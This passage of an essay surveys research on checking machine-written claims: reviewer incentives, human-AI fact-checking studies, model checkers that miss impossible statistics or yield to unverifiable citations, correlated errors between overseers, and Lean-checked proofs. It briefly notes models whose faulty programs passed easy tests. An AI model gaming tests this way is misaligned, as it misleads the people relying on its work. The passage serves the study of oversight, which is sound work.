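| Share of claims that are false | A missed error is | False claims caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | as bad as a false alarm | 34% | 6% |
| 1.8% | as bad as a false alarm | 0.1% | almost none |
| 1.8% | 50 times as bad | 69% | 26% |

At the error rate found in Grokipedia, a reviewer who only wanted to minimize wrong decisions would do best to approve almost every claim. To get this reviewer to catch most of the errors, an employer would have to treat each missed error as 50 times worse than a false alarm. In a text with 1,000 claims, the reviewer would then catch about 12 of the 18 false ones and flag 255 true ones. Paying reviewers for each document they finish instead encourages them to approve claims without catching the errors.

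Airport security software commonly adds images of fake weapons to scans to keep screeners attentive. A supervisor could similarly plant false claims in the text a reviewer checks. If this brought the share of false claims up to a quarter, the first row of the table would apply and the reviewer would have reason to stay alert. However, the planted claims would have to resemble real errors, and someone would have to remove them all afterwards.

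Supervisors could also tell reviewers which planted errors they had missed. Dong and colleagues used planted errors only to measure detection, so their study doesn't show whether this would help. Feedback did help people recognise machine-written Czech, but they were learning to recognise a style. Telling a reviewer that one date was wrong teaches them little about how to spot another. Feedback seems more likely to make reviewers try harder and object more readily than to improve their knowledge.

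### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant may do less harm if it helps people check a claim without telling them what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

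The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right more often, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output for the 280 hard sentences. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters with no help, so the evidence did not make them less accurate.

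Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the checker was right, the best result of any group. When the checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and overall they gained nothing. The raters had read several warnings that the summary and evidence could mislead them.

The benefit of showing raters only evidence is less certain than it looks. It was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be a 37% chance of at least one result below .05, assuming the tests were independent. In a follow-up, combining the checker with evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with the earlier 89.3%. But the raters had more practice by then, and in a later round, after still more practice, combining the checker with unassisted raters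 gave 90.3%.

Practice also changed which help was useful. With practice, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. By then, evidence made no significant difference, and showing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse. An organisation that tested a tool on new reviewers could therefore keep using it even once they had enough practice that it made their ratings worse.

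Other forms of help have had mixed results. One of the nine was a simple debate, in which raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They did no better or worse than people with no help, perhaps because they ignored both outputs. Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the text under discussion. They also covered CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

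### When the checker is also a model

If people add little to a good checker, an organisation may decide to leave the checking to models, which don't get bored by long lists of claims. The risk is that models can overlook errors they are able to recognise, as *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found.

Researchers showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics. In one version, a survey of 2,400 customers had a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. If about 75% of customers stay, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or about 0.9 points, so the interval should be roughly 3.5 points wide.

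When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they named the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. The best model identified a subtler flaw in a marketing study only 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a user could not have told from criticism alone whether a claim was flawed.

When the models had to combine the four sources into one estimate, they mostly stopped using their ability to spot impossible statistics. Averaged over the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a source's method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. The models whose written reasoning was available questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases. Even when they did, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reviewer who asks a model to summarise several reports is asking it to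 combine sources, and may wrongly assume that it has also checked their statistics.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check the numbers, and describe the result as blanket scepticism. Their figures are a little more encouraging for some models. They measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 means that it adopted this source's figure. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones. When it was told to verify that the statistics were consistent, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.63, so impossible statistics now had less influence than valid ones. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered the scores further, to 0.28 and 0.50, so sound evidence also lost a good deal of its influence. The same checklist raised both scores for a smaller model, Qwen 32B.

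Newer models can also be swayed by citations they can't check. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. When the users cited a source that the model couldn't open, five of the seven changed their answers more readily, and four became worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Ding's participants likewise trusted answers slightly more when the answers had citations, though they seldom opened them. Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling good corrections from bad ones. Instructing models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mostly raised or lowered their willingness to accept any correction, and made just one model better at telling good from bad.

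Machine checkers also do worse on details. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers to test AI systems that review scientific papers. They mapped how each paper's statements support one another and found that the more steps a contradiction was from a main claim, the less often the systems caught it. Some of the contradictions may have been easier to notice than real mistakes, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't flow properly from the surrounding text. The test also covers only errors that conflict with something else in the paper, so it doesn't show how well the systems would catch an error like a wrong date that appears only once in an encyclopedia article.

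Adding a second model helps less than it seems to. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), when two overseers judge the same claims, the share of false claims that both accept is at most the better overseer's error rate. It is at least the product of their error rates, unless they tend to err on different claims. For example, if each accepts 10% of false claims and they don't tend to err on different ones, both will accept between 1% and 10%.

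Where the figure falls in that range depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If both have the error rate e and the correlation is φ, the share is

e² + φ × e × (1 − e).

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of models and people. If those correlations applied here and each checker missed 10% of false claims, two models would both miss 6.4% of them, and a model and a person would both miss 4.7%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A person is therefore a more useful second checker than another model with the same error rate, but only if the person judges the claim before seeing the model's verdict.

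### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, a computer can check a machine-written argument, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds right. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that identifies the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

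Reading the Lean proof at one line a second without a break would take more than 16 months, but nobody needs to do it. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks the proof, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Confidence, length and citations don't affect the check, and the kernel examines the last line the same way as the first. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also uncovered a problem in one of the published arguments, which they had to work around.

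People still have to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the definitions and the final theorem, as written in Lean, mean what mathematicians intend, because the kernel would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. But experts then need to read only a few pages closely instead of millions of lines.

A proof assistant such as Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but logic alone can't check most of what an encyclopedia contains. To find out whether Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, managed the White Sox, someone has to consult records and decide which Bill Adair they describe.

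Mechanical checks can still replace a reader's judgement for some parts of the work. Programmers can run tests, although Wen's models produced faulty programs that passed the easy tests. In Jain's experiment, the system guaranteed that every quotation appeared word for word on the cited page. The same check on a machine-written encyclopedia would catch invented quotations automatically. Reviewers could then spend their time checking whether each quotation supports the claim and whether the cited page is accurate.
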